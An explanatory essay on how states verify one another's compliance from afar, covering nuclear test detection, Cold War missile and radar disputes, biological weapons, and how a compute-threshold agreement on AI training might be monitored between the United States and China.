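# Can a State Verify Another State's Compliance by Its Own Means? From Nuclear Tests and Geoengineering to AI Development

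## What does it mean to verify another state's conduct by one's own means?

States that agree to limit a dangerous activity usually want a way to check on each other. Suppose a government promises not to explode nuclear devices underground, or not to train artificial intelligence (AI) systems above a certain size. Its partner has no inspectors in the country and no right to send any. The partner can still learn things from a distance, including through satellites, instruments on its own soil, and ships and aircraft in international waters and airspace. Is that enough to tell whether the first government is keeping its promise?

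Arms-control specialists use *monitoring* to mean collecting observations and *verification* to mean judging from them whether a party is complying with an agreement. A state can monitor without verifying. For about a decade, the United States photographed Soviet missile sites from orbit when no treaty yet limited the missiles, so there was no agreement to check the photographs against.

### From a signal to a breach

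Getting from an instrument reading to an accusation takes four steps. Detection means noticing a departure from the *baseline*, the record of normal conditions. Identification means working out what kind of activity produced the signal. *Attribution* means establishing who carried it out. For airborne gas or dust, analysts rely on *source inversion*, which calculates backwards from measurements to the place, time and size of the release. Finally, the government judges whether the activity breaks the agreement, which depends as much on the agreement's wording as on the evidence.

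A hypothetical case shows how a state can succeed at one step of verification and fail at the next. Two countries, Arden and Belmar, agree not to test engines for long-range missiles. One night an infrared sensor on an Arden satellite records a burst of heat in the Belmar desert, but Arden's analysts cannot tell whether it came from a rocket engine or burning gas at an oil well. A week later another satellite photographs a concrete test stand with fresh scorch marks, which makes an engine by far the best explanation. But Belmar rents the land to a foreign launch company, and Arden cannot tell whether the company or Belmar's army fired the engine. Months later, a shipping record links the engine to the army. Belmar then replies that the army was testing an engine for a satellite launcher, which the agreement allows. The two kinds of engine look nearly the same, so Arden still cannot show a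 breach.

Arden could also have raised a *false alarm*, mistaking a signal with an innocent cause for a violation, if it had protested after the first night and the heat had come from an oil well. False alarms add up quickly when innocent events are common. If Arden's sensors record 1,000 harmless bursts of heat a year and its analysts misread 1% of them, they will report ten engine tests that never took place. If Belmar cheats once that year and Arden catches it, ten of the eleven alarms will be false. Arden can reduce false alarms by requiring a stronger signal, but it will then miss more small violations.

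### Whose instruments, and with whose help

*National technical means* are the satellites, sensors and other systems that a state itself operates to observe another state without entering its territory. The vague phrase entered treaties with the 1972 SALT arms agreements, when American officials worried that Moscow would resent open talk of spy satellites. The term covers cameras in orbit, infrared sensors that detect the heat of a missile launch, radars that track the missile in flight, receivers that pick up its radio signals, seismometers, and aircraft that collect particles downwind of a nuclear test.

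The observed state can make this work easier or harder. *Cooperative measures* are steps it takes to make itself easier to check, such as declaring how many missiles it owns or opening its silo doors at agreed times so that a passing satellite can photograph what is inside. The satellite is still a national technical means, though the picture depends on the observed state's help. *On-site inspection* requires much more of the observed state, since foreign or international inspectors enter the facility.

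International organisations, rather than individual states, carry out some monitoring. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations, inspects civilian nuclear plants around the world. *Trust, but P(verify)*, by Panda and James McKeon (2026), distinguishes this work, in which inspectors confirm that a state's civilian nuclear programme is civilian, from arms-control verification, which lets the parties to an agreement judge one another. Panda and McKeon complain that writers on AI tend to treat the two models as one. They add that verification between states can be very intrusive, as under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, or entirely remote, as with the International Monitoring System, a worldwide network of sensors built for the nuclear test ban. Although that network is remote, it is not a national means of verification, because an international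 organisation runs it and its stations are in states that have agreed to host them.

The IAEA's record shows why states also keep their own instruments. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which 175 states had by June 2020, the agency checks that a state does not divert its *declared* nuclear material to weapons. Iraq had such an agreement, but after the 1991 Gulf War it emerged that Iraq had also been running an undeclared weapons programme. The safeguards system had been unable to rule out such a programme, according to the National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021). The agency responded in 1997 with a model protocol that gives inspectors wider access and covers a state's nuclear activities as a whole; more than 135 states have signed one. Inspectors who start from a declaration can account for all the material listed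 and still miss a building that the state left out. Satellites can observe sites whether or not a state has declared them, but they have trouble detecting what is under a roof.

Governments also learn a great deal from national sources that are not technical. An engineer may tell a foreign embassy about a secret plant. Customs records may show who bought specialised equipment, and bank transfers may show who paid for it. Writers on AI agreements often mistakenly count whistleblowers, customs data and financial intelligence as national technical means. The distinction matters because arms treaties have forbidden the parties to interfere with each other's technical means but have not given informants the same protection, so a state that jails an informant has not broken such a clause. *Independent national detection* is the wider term for everything a state can learn by its own efforts, including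 human sources, trade data and open sources as well as satellites and sensors.

### How much doubt is acceptable?

No state can expect to catch every violation, so treaty-makers have settled on less demanding standards. INFCIRC/153, the IAEA document that sets out the safeguards obligations of states party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, combines two of them. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the objective as "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", together with deterrence through the risk of early detection.

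Detection is timely if it comes early enough for the other state to respond. If a violation takes time *G* to give the cheater a real gain, and the other state needs time *R* to respond, then detection must come within *G* − *R* of the start. For example, if a secret weapons programme needs 24 months and the other state needs nine months to respond, that state has 15 months to detect the programme. If a violation gives the cheater a real gain in six months, even instant detection comes too late, and the same state has to prepare its response in advance or do without the agreement.

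Significant means large enough to matter. Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan on arms control, defended the 1987 missile treaty on this ground in a speech that December; the text survives in a file with the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). The treaty abolished a class of American and Soviet missiles and let American inspectors count the Soviet ones, watch their destruction, and return to the old bases at short notice. Nitze conceded that the Soviets could still hide a missile. Only inspections anywhere and at any time, with no right of refusal, would offer hope of a guarantee, and Washington did not want Soviet inspectors to have that access in America. But he argued that a hidden missile would be of little use. To turn a few of them into a working force, the Soviets would have to test them, train troops and maintain bases, all of which,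 he said, the United States could detect.

That reasoning depends on knowing roughly how many missiles existed, and officials in Washington disagreed about the number. A February 1988 clipping from the *New York City Tribune*, in the same CIA file, describes a Pentagon split over the treaty. Its unnamed sources claimed that the defence secretary had asked the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency to lower his estimate of the Soviet SS-20 force, the main missile at issue. The Soviets had declared 650. One newspaper's anonymous sources are weak evidence that the defence secretary made this request, but inspectors who watch 650 declared missiles being destroyed can't tell from that whether the Soviets had more.

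Governments therefore have to decide how much doubt to accept. In 1962 and 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were trying to ban all nuclear tests. Seismometers could detect underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the United States wanted the right to inspect the sites of some unexplained tremors each year. It had long insisted on between 12 and 20 inspections, but by late 1962 its ambassador was asking for eight to ten, according to President Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963). The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had meanwhile dropped his absolute opposition to inspection, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, but he would accept no more than two or three. In April 1963, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to him that the gap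 had narrowed to three against seven. They attributed the remaining difference to "two different lines of reasoning", according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963).

A calculation with made-up figures shows roughly how much the gap between three and seven visits mattered. Suppose that 50 tremors a year stay unexplained, that five of them are secret tests, and that inspectors choose sites at random. Three visits would then have about a 28% chance of reaching at least one test site, seven visits about 55%, and twenty visits about 93%. With a single secret test among the 50, the chances fall to 6%, 14% and 40%. Real inspectors would pick the most suspicious tremors and do better. Seven visits are plainly better than three, but neither number comes near certainty. Better seismology can shorten the list of unexplained tremors and so justify fewer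 visits, but governments still have to decide what risk of missing a test is tolerable.

An essay on AI verification in War on the Rocks, an American publication on security policy, also argues that each number of inspections proposed in 1963 was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The leaders' words support this reading. Khrushchev told Kennedy in January that he still considered inspection unnecessary and was offering a few visits only for the sake of agreement. Kennedy called inspections essential, citing the concern of Congress among his reasons. He recognised Khrushchev's fear that inspectors would spy on the way to a site, and offered to accept any reasonable precaution against it.

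The two sides disagreed about the order of negotiation as well as the number of inspections. Khrushchev wanted to fix the quota first and leave the procedures for later, while the Western side thought it could hardly agree on a number before it knew what an inspector would be free to do. They never resolved the dispute, and the treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground.

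### What a limit on AI would count

An AI model is a computer program with a very large set of internal numbers, and *training* adjusts those numbers until the model performs well on a large body of text, images or other data. Training the biggest models takes many thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. The chips sit in *data centres*, buildings full of computers with large electricity supplies and cooling equipment. Engineers measure the size of a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, called *FLOPs* (short for floating-point operations). The largest runs use more than 10^25 FLOPs, a one followed by 25 zeros.

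Since chips differ in speed, analysts often express computing capacity in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same amount. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. Ten thousand of them running for 90 days, at an assumed 40% of full speed, would complete about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A *compute threshold* is the amount of computation above which an agreement or law forbids or regulates an AI activity. Under the European Union's AI Act, general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP are presumed to carry extra duties. *Hidden capacity* means AI chips or data centres that a state has not declared and that others do not know about.

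The essay in War on the Rocks describes a hypothetical threshold agreement between the United States and China. Each would declare in advance any training run above a set size and submit it to monitoring. A state could undermine such an agreement in ways that defeat different steps of verification. It could hide a cluster of chips, which its partner would first have to detect. It could split one run among several firms or countries, so that its partner might observe every data centre involved and still fail to add up the total or identify who is behind it. Or it could use better algorithms to gain capability from the same computation while staying within the limit, leaving no breach to find. The scheme also depends on both governments wanting early warning of each other's progress more than they want to surprise each other, which the essay assumes without trying to prove.

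The question is pressing in late 2026 because prominent AI industry figures, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, have called for companies to "pace" the frontier, and the United States and China would each want to know whether the other was slowing down too. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed in September to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November.

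Their aims so far are modest. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the dialogue to cover methods of testing models before release and a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. President Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails. When he met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, the two promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. That promise sets no limit on training, and a satellite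 could hardly check whether it is kept. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

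## How do states detect and attribute nuclear explosions?

The United States began building a system to detect foreign nuclear tests while it was still the only country with nuclear weapons. Lewis Strauss, who had just joined the Atomic Energy Commission, asked James Forrestal, the first defence secretary, whether the military could detect a Soviet test from a distance. *Detecting the Soviet Bomb*, by Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, reports that it could not. In September 1947 Dwight Eisenhower, then the army's chief of staff, made the air force responsible for detecting foreign tests. The air force set up a secret office, AFOAT-1, which by spring 1949 was running an interim network that included aircraft with filters to catch radioactive dust.

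### The first Soviet test

On 3 September 1949 one of these aircraft flew from Japan to Alaska. Technicians checked its filters with a Geiger counter and found traces of radioactivity. According to Burr (2009), this was the system's 112th alert, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the previous 111. The CIA had estimated that the Soviets would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953, and its analysts repeated that date in a paper three days before President Truman announced the Soviet test.

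The air force therefore had to rule out another false alarm. It sent up more flights, and a contractor, Tracerlab, analysed the dust. The Los Alamos weapons laboratory examined a sample separately and found mostly fission products, the fragments of split atoms, which were probably no more than a month old. The navy had been secretly collecting rainwater in Alaska and Washington, and found debris in that too. British aircraft, alerted by the US government, collected more debris north of Scotland. The US Weather Bureau then traced the winds backwards, an early use of source inversion, and dated the explosion to between 27 and 29 August. It had taken place on the 29th, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. AFOAT-1 concluded that the device was a plutonium bomb with a layer of uranium around its core.

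A panel led by Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the war, reviewed the evidence, and Robert Oppenheimer was among the scientists who endorsed the finding. On 23 September, Truman (1949) announced the explosion in *Atomic Explosion Occurs in the U.S.S.R*, without explaining how the United States knew about it.

The debris proved that a nuclear explosion had happened, but it gave only a rough idea of where. The air force's chief of staff, Hoyt Vandenberg, wrote to the defence secretary of an explosion "over the Asiatic land mass". Attributing it to the Soviet Union was easy because no other country in that region was close to having a bomb. Analysts later re-examined acoustic records that had seemed useless and found weak signals at two stations. Burr reports that these apparently fixed the site to within 100 miles and the time to within ten minutes. In responding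 to Truman's announcement, the Soviet government did not acknowledge the test and tried to give the impression that it had possessed the bomb since 1947.

AFOAT-1 later became the Air Force Technical Applications Center (AFTAC), which still runs the American detection system. Its task changed as testing moved underground, where rock traps most of the debris. In 1959 a scientific panel under Lloyd Berkner recommended a large effort in seismology, the study of waves in the Earth. According to the National Academies, the Defense Department has paid for a seismological research programme ever since, and the United States deployed public and secret recording stations.

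### What each signal proves on its own

Analysts measure an explosion's *yield*, or energy, in kilotons, each equal to 1,000 tons of TNT. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima had a yield of about 15 kilotons.

*Seismic waves* are the main evidence of an underground test. According to the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), they weaken little with distance between about 2,500 and 9,000 kilometres from their source, so a state can monitor a very large country from stations outside that country's borders. The waves' arrival times at several stations give the place, depth and time of the event, and their size gives a rough yield. Closer stations can detect smaller explosions. The Council put the smallest underground explosion that seismologists could detect at about 200 tons from a global distance, 20 tons from within about 1,600 kilometres, and 5 tons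 with instruments at the test site, which would need the tester's consent.

Analysts can usually use seismic data to distinguish an explosion from an earthquake, but not a nuclear explosion from a chemical one of the same size. *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions* (Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, 1998) found no systematic difference between the strongest signals that the two kinds of explosion produce in hard rock.

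*Hydroacoustic* sensors detect explosions under water. A layer of the deep ocean carries sound so well that a few stations can cover most of the world's seas, and in much of the open ocean they can detect explosions equivalent to less than a ton of TNT. An underwater explosion also creates a gas bubble that swells and shrinks as it rises, which produces a repeating pulse in the recording. This pulse distinguishes an explosion from an earthquake, although a very shallow blast may not produce it. The sound cannot show whether the explosive was nuclear, but large chemical explosions at sea are extremely rare, so any large explosion there would get close attention.

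*Infrasound* is sound too low for people to hear, and an explosion in the air can send it thousands of kilometres. In 2011, with 42 stations working, the international network could detect a one-kiloton explosion over about 80% of the Earth's surface. The network's range depends on winds in the stratosphere and is greatest around January and July. Infrasound alone is weak evidence of a nuclear test, because meteors and chemical explosions also produce it. The network's data centre has sometimes had to switch off its automatic infrasound processing because it produced too many false alarms.

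*Radionuclides*, or radioactive atoms, can show that an explosion was nuclear. Fission in an explosion produces them in known proportions, which differ from those in reactor releases. Because each kind decays at its own rate, the proportions also show roughly when the explosion happened. An explosion in the open air scatters radioactive particles widely, but an underground one may release only gases, especially xenon, which reacts with almost nothing and seeps out through cracks in the rock.

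The National Research Council reported a calculation that the finished international network would have about a 97% chance of detecting a one-kiloton atmospheric explosion within 14 days. The chance was 88% for an underground explosion of that size, assuming that a tenth of the xenon escaped promptly, but much less may escape. The Council thought that xenon might be detectable off site after at least half of underground tests near a kiloton or larger. Because many of the other tests might release no detectable xenon, a search that finds none is poor evidence that an explosion was chemical. Delay makes the search harder because half of the xenon-133 decays every five days, leaving only one part in 64 after 30 days.

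Reactors that make medical isotopes release radioactive xenon, as nuclear explosions do, and a few times a year the monitoring network assigns its highest suspicion rating to gas from sources like these reactors. Wind models can trace the gas only to a broad area, so analysts usually rely on seismic or acoustic records to find the exact location.

*Satellites* detect the light, radio pulse and radiation from explosions in the atmosphere and in space. A nuclear explosion in air flashes twice. The first flash fades within a fraction of a second as the shock wave forms an opaque shell around the fireball, and the second, longer flash follows when the shell thins. Few natural events look like this, so a clean double flash is strong evidence of a nuclear explosion. The United States has suitable sensors on its GPS and missile-warning satellites. They are supplied by Energy Department laboratories,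 including Sandia, which also works on detecting aerosols in the stratosphere. The sensors cannot detect a test that stays underground.

Analysts use one signal to decide where to look for another. After a suspicious tremor, AFTAC calculates where any escaping gas would drift and sends an aircraft there to collect it. The location of an underground test normally also shows which state was responsible, since governments control what happens beneath their own territory. Analysts can't attribute an explosion over the open ocean this way.

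### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

Seismologists have to distinguish any nuclear test from many other seismic events. About 21 seismic events a day exceed magnitude 4, and the number rises roughly tenfold with each one-unit drop in magnitude. A system that detects events down to magnitude 3 must therefore sort through about 77,000 a year. If analysts wrongly flagged one in a thousand, they would have to investigate about 77 false alarms a year.

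Seismologists can rule out many events by their depth, because nobody can place a bomb ten kilometres down. For the rest, they look at how the rock moved. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, producing strong P waves, which squeeze and stretch the rock along their path and arrive first. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other. This produces strong S waves, which shake the ground from side to side, and strong surface waves.

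Seismologists traditionally distinguish underground explosions from earthquakes by comparing two magnitudes. The body-wave magnitude (m<sub>b</sub>) measures waves that travel through the Earth's interior, and the surface-wave magnitude (M<sub>s</sub>) measures waves that travel along its surface. When a shallow earthquake and an underground explosion have the same m<sub>b</sub>, the earthquake normally has the larger M<sub>s</sub>. But the surface waves of small events disappear into background noise, so for these seismologists compare P and S waves at high frequencies, using stations within about 1,600 kilometres. In favourable regions, they have identified explosions of only a few tons this way. The method works less well in places such as the Middle East, where the crust weakens S waves more than P waves, which can make an earthquake look like an explosion.

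The rules also need testing against real explosions. North Korea's nuclear tests in 2006 and 2009 were easy to detect, but the international data centre's M<sub>s</sub>:m<sub>b</sub> rule nearly screened them out as earthquakes. The organisation adopted a new rule in 2010.

In the early 1990s, some specialists also expected blasts from mining and construction, which use several million tons of explosive a year, to overwhelm any attempt to monitor a complete test ban. A simple calculation gave hundreds of blasts a year above magnitude 4.5 and thousands more between 3.5 and 4.5. Khalturin and colleagues compared the magnitudes of several hundred chemical explosions with the amounts of explosive used. They found that a typical industrial blast was 1.5 to 2 magnitude units weaker than a single charge of the same size in hard rock, largely because miners set off many small charges in sequence.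 The actual number of detectable blasts was about a hundred times smaller than the simple calculation had predicted.

### Muffling an explosion

A state could try to hide a test by exploding the device in a large underground cavity to weaken the seismic signal, a technique called *decoupling*. In a tight hole, the blast crushes the surrounding rock and drives a strong wave through it. A large cavity gives the hot gas room to expand, so the gas presses less hard on the walls and sends out a weaker wave.

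A five-kiloton explosion in hard rock at Semipalatinsk would have a magnitude of about 5.0. Khalturin and colleagues estimate that a fully muffled one would measure between 3 and 3.5. Each unit of magnitude is a tenfold difference in wave size, so the muffled waves would be roughly 30 to 90 times smaller. They would also be harder to pick out, because earthquakes of that size are far more common.

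Muffling a test in a cavity makes xenon more likely to escape. An explosion in a tight hole heats and shocks the surrounding rock, which helps to seal in the gas, and a cavity loses much of this effect. The weaker signal may also still be detected. The National Academies judged that, even with perfect muffling, a tester in Asia, Europe, North Africa or North America would have to stay below one kiloton to keep the risk of detection by the international network to 10% or less. A state might therefore hide a very small test, but it could not count on hiding one the size of the Hiroshima bomb.

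### The quarrel over 150 kilotons

For most of the Cold War's last two decades, the main argument about Soviet nuclear tests was over their size. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1974, limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Tests near that limit were easy to detect, but to judge whether they were legal, the Americans had to estimate their yield from their seismic magnitude.

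Seismologists do this with a formula based on past explosions of known size. American scientists knew the yields of tests in Nevada but had little reliable information about Soviet ones. Rock differs between the two places. The old, stable rock around Semipalatinsk carries P waves efficiently, while the ground beneath Nevada absorbs more of their energy, so the same bomb produces a larger magnitude in Kazakhstan. Khalturin and colleagues give these relationships, where *Y* is the yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base 10:

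- Semipalatinsk: m<sub>b</sub> = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*
- Nevada: m<sub>b</sub> = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*

Suppose the Soviets exploded exactly 150 kilotons, the most the treaty allowed. The logarithm of 150 is 2.176, so the magnitude would be 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176, or 6.08. An American analyst who applied the Nevada formula would subtract 3.92 from 6.08 and divide by 0.81 to get 2.667, the logarithm of the estimated yield. That yield is about 465 kilotons, so a legal test would appear to be about three times the limit.

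| Actual yield at Semipalatinsk (kilotons) | Magnitude | Yield according to the Nevada formula (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.20 | about 40 |
| 44 | 5.68 | about 150 |
| 100 | 5.95 | about 320 |
| 150 | 6.08 | about 465 |

With the Nevada formula, any Soviet test above about 44 kilotons would have looked like a violation. The size of the error depends on the formulas used. A pair published by the National Academies would put a legal 150-kiloton test at about 420 kilotons, and the National Research Council's pair would put it at about 510.

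The Reagan administration told Congress in the 1980s that Soviet tests had likely violated the 150-kiloton limit. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, replied that such claims were wrong and came from failing to allow properly for the geology. The measurements support them. The largest Soviet tests under the treaty had magnitudes of about 6.1, according to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997). That magnitude corresponds to about 158 kilotons under the Semipalatinsk formula, but about 490 under the Nevada formula. Seismologists who used surface waves, which do not show the same difference between sites as P waves, found that the seven largest Soviet tests up to 1982 were nearly identical in size and close to 150 kilotons. This clustering at the legal limit suggests that the Soviet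 Union was observing it.

Yield estimates are uncertain even with the right formula. An error of 0.1 in the magnitude changes the estimated yield by about 36%, so a test of exactly 150 kilotons could be estimated at anywhere from 110 to 204. A bomb's designers cannot predict its yield perfectly either. The two governments had anticipated this and agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, although either side could ask for consultations about them.

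The Americans lacked an independent measurement of a Soviet explosion's yield. The treaty provided for the two countries to exchange geological data and yields for calibration, but neither ratified it until 1990. In the *Joint Verification Experiment* of 1988, each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site, one in Nevada in August and one at Semipalatinsk in September. The Americans lowered a cable into a hole near the device. As the shock wave spread through the rock, it crushed the cable, and they calculated the yield from how fast the cable shortened, without using seismology.

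Distant seismometers recorded the same explosions, so scientists could match a magnitude to a measured yield and directly check the constant 4.45 in the Semipalatinsk formula. Ringdal (1989) compared Soviet yield figures for other tests with recordings made in Norway of another kind of seismic wave, Lg, and found that Lg could give very accurate yields for explosions large enough to record clearly. The threshold treaty entered into force in December 1990. American instruments had detected the Soviet tests without Soviet help, but determining their yields required Soviet cooperation.

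### Two disputed events

On 22 September 1979, an American Vela satellite, built to watch for nuclear explosions, recorded a double flash near the Prince Edward Islands, in the ocean between South Africa and Antarctica. Aircraft searched for radioactive debris and found none. In 1980, a White House panel of scientists led by Jack Ruina of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology concluded that the flash was probably not a nuclear explosion. The satellite's two light sensors had disagreed about its brightness in a way not seen in known tests. The panel suggested that a tiny meteoroid might have struck the satellite and knocked loose fragments that reflected sunlight into the sensors.

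Many intelligence analysts and weapons scientists disagreed, and navy researchers pointed to underwater sounds from about the same time. Suspicion fell on Israel and South Africa, perhaps acting together, but neither has admitted a test. Experts have never agreed on what the flash was. If it was a bomb, nobody could tell whose it was from the location, because ships of any country could have been there.

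The opposite mistake occurred in August 1997, when seismometers recorded a tremor of about magnitude 3.5 near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has a test site. American officials already knew of activity at the site, so they suspected a secret nuclear explosion before anyone had a good location for the tremor. Using data from more stations, including several in northern Europe, seismologists then placed it under the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometres from the site. A smaller tremor had followed from the same area a few hours later, as an aftershock would. By November the CIA had accepted that the event was not a nuclear test.

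### National systems and the international network

The International Monitoring System, set up for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, combines four of the methods: seismic, hydroacoustic, infrasound and radionuclide. It is designed to have 321 stations and 16 laboratories, according to the CTBTO (2025), the treaty organisation in Vienna that runs it. As of 2026, 307 of these 337 facilities were certified, according to the organisation's announcement in Scoop, *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*. The stations are already working, but no state can demand an on-site inspection under the treaty until it enters into force, which requires nine more ratifications.

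Unlike the international network, AFTAC has satellites and can send aircraft after a drifting cloud of gas that might miss every fixed station. It can also concentrate its sensors on the countries that concern the United States, whereas the treaty spreads its stations evenly around the world. The National Research Council judged the American system superior overall.

But the Council warned that secrecy limits how far Washington can use its results in diplomacy. Every member state can see and check the international network's data, which gives governments a common starting point in a dispute. The network also has stations in places where the United States would struggle to put its own. As of 2012, the two systems shared 22 seismic and three hydroacoustic stations.

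The treaty organisation detects and locates events and screens out those that look clearly like earthquakes, but the treaty leaves it to governments to decide whether an event was a nuclear explosion and who was responsible. A country without a strong detection system of its own can study the organisation's data, though it may depend on others to interpret them.

The CTBTO's monitoring network can currently detect nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima yield, according to *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026). It detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. Using 2007 data, the National Research Council estimated that the network's seismic stations could detect smaller explosions, of 90 to 220 tons, across Asia, Europe and North Africa. Those estimates were for the regions with the best coverage and were based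 on the smallest tremor that at least three stations would probably record. For the whole world, assuming rock that carries seismic waves poorly, the Council's estimate was 560 tons, close to Floyd's. The Council also cautioned that confirming a nuclear explosion at such low yields would probably take more evidence, such as radioactive debris.

Floyd acknowledged in April 2026 that his organisation was "way less confident" about explosions below 500 tonnes, Rudaw reports. In June 2020 the network recorded two tremors, 12 seconds apart, that were far below that level. The tremors figured in an allegation the United States made in 2026 of a secret Chinese test, but Floyd said the network's data alone could not establish their cause with confidence.

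## Which weapons programmes could be watched from outside, and which could not?

A nuclear explosion sends waves, gas and dust across borders, but a missile in its silo gives off almost nothing, so a government has to photograph another's missiles to count them. By 1969, when the United States and the Soviet Union opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), both had satellites that could do so. The State Department's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* reports that intensive research went into how to verify an agreement without access to the other side's territory. The negotiators therefore limited objects that satellites could count.

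### Counting launchers

The talks produced two agreements in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against missiles, and the *Interim Agreement* (1972) froze the number of launchers (the silos and submarine tubes that missiles are fired from) for long-range missiles. Neither side could start building more fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. The United States could have up to 710 launchers on 44 modern submarines, and the Soviet Union up to 950 on 62.

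Missile silos are hard to hide during construction. An American Minuteman silo was about 24 metres deep and 7.6 metres across, so digging one left some 1,100 cubic metres of earth on the surface, according to *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025), a report for the Federation of American Scientists. In 2021, private analysts using commercial satellite pictures took two months to find hundreds of new silos in northern China.

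Warheads are much harder to count than launchers because they sit under the missile's nose cone. The Interim Agreement did not limit warheads, and both countries were starting to fit several to each missile, so their arsenals could grow while the number of launchers stayed the same.

Limiting missile size was also difficult. The two sides agreed not to enlarge their silos "significantly", which they took to mean by more than 10–15%. But a silo made 15% wider and 15% deeper would have about 52% more volume. They also failed to agree on what counted as a "heavy" missile, so the United States announced its own definition, which did not bind the Soviet Union. The Soviets later converted silos that had held the SS-11 to take the SS-19, a much larger missile with up to six warheads.

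Under Article V of the Interim Agreement, each party would verify the other's compliance by its own national technical means. Each promised "not to interfere with the national technical means of verification of the other Party" and not to use "deliberate concealment measures" that impeded verification. But neither had to change its existing building practices, so a shipyard that already worked under a roof could continue to do so. Morić and Korda write that both SALT agreements provided for short-notice inspections, but the Interim Agreement contains no such provision.

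### Listening to missile tests

During a test flight, a missile radios its designers measurements such as its acceleration and the moment each stage separates. A foreign state that intercepts this *telemetry* can estimate how much weight the missile carries and how many warheads it releases, neither of which it can learn from photographs of a closed silo.

Telemetry became more important with SALT II, signed in 1979, which limited missiles with multiple warheads. Once a side had tested a missile type with more than one warhead, every launcher for that type counted as holding a multiple-warhead missile, so each side had to follow the other's tests. By then the Soviet Union was encrypting some telemetry. The treaty allowed encryption except where it impeded verification, but the Americans would struggle to prove that a channel they could not read contained data they needed. In 1984, the Reagan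 administration accused the Soviets of breaking this rule. The US Senate never ratified SALT II, although both countries generally observed its provisions until 1986.

The START treaty of 1991 banned the encryption and jamming of telemetry in nearly all missile tests and required each side to hand over its recordings, with the information needed to interpret them. New START, signed in 2010, reduced this to an exchange of telemetry from up to five launches a year. It did not limit the weight a missile could carry, as START had, so the two governments had less need of telemetry for verification.

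### A radar and an epidemic

The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, because a radar deep inland could also help guide interceptor missiles. In 1983, American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It was about 750 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east, across thousands of kilometres of Soviet territory.

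Moscow said the radar would track objects in space, which the treaty allowed. But it closely resembled a radar at Pechora that the Soviets acknowledged was for early warning. They let members of the US Congress visit the disputed radar in 1987, and in October 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted it violated the treaty. Satellite images had shown where the radar was and which way it faced, but the two governments argued for six years about its purpose.

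Satellites were far less useful for monitoring the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing or stockpiling such weapons but has no inspection system. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place under Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made drugs and vaccines.

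In April 1979, an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory there, while the Soviets blamed contaminated meat. Some prominent American scientists found the Soviet account plausible. Satellites could photograph the laboratory, but the pictures could not show whether the victims had inhaled the bacteria or eaten them. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American scientists visited the city and carried out a kind of source inversion, using patients instead of instruments. They plotted where the victims had been at the time of the outbreak and found that most had been in a narrow band downwind of the laboratory.

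Outsiders learned the programme's scale mainly from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, moved to the United States in 1992, the year President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme.

### Silos and fermenters

Outsiders could find the radar much more easily than the germ weapons. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain such differences with two properties of a technology. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell its military form from its civilian one. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use it.

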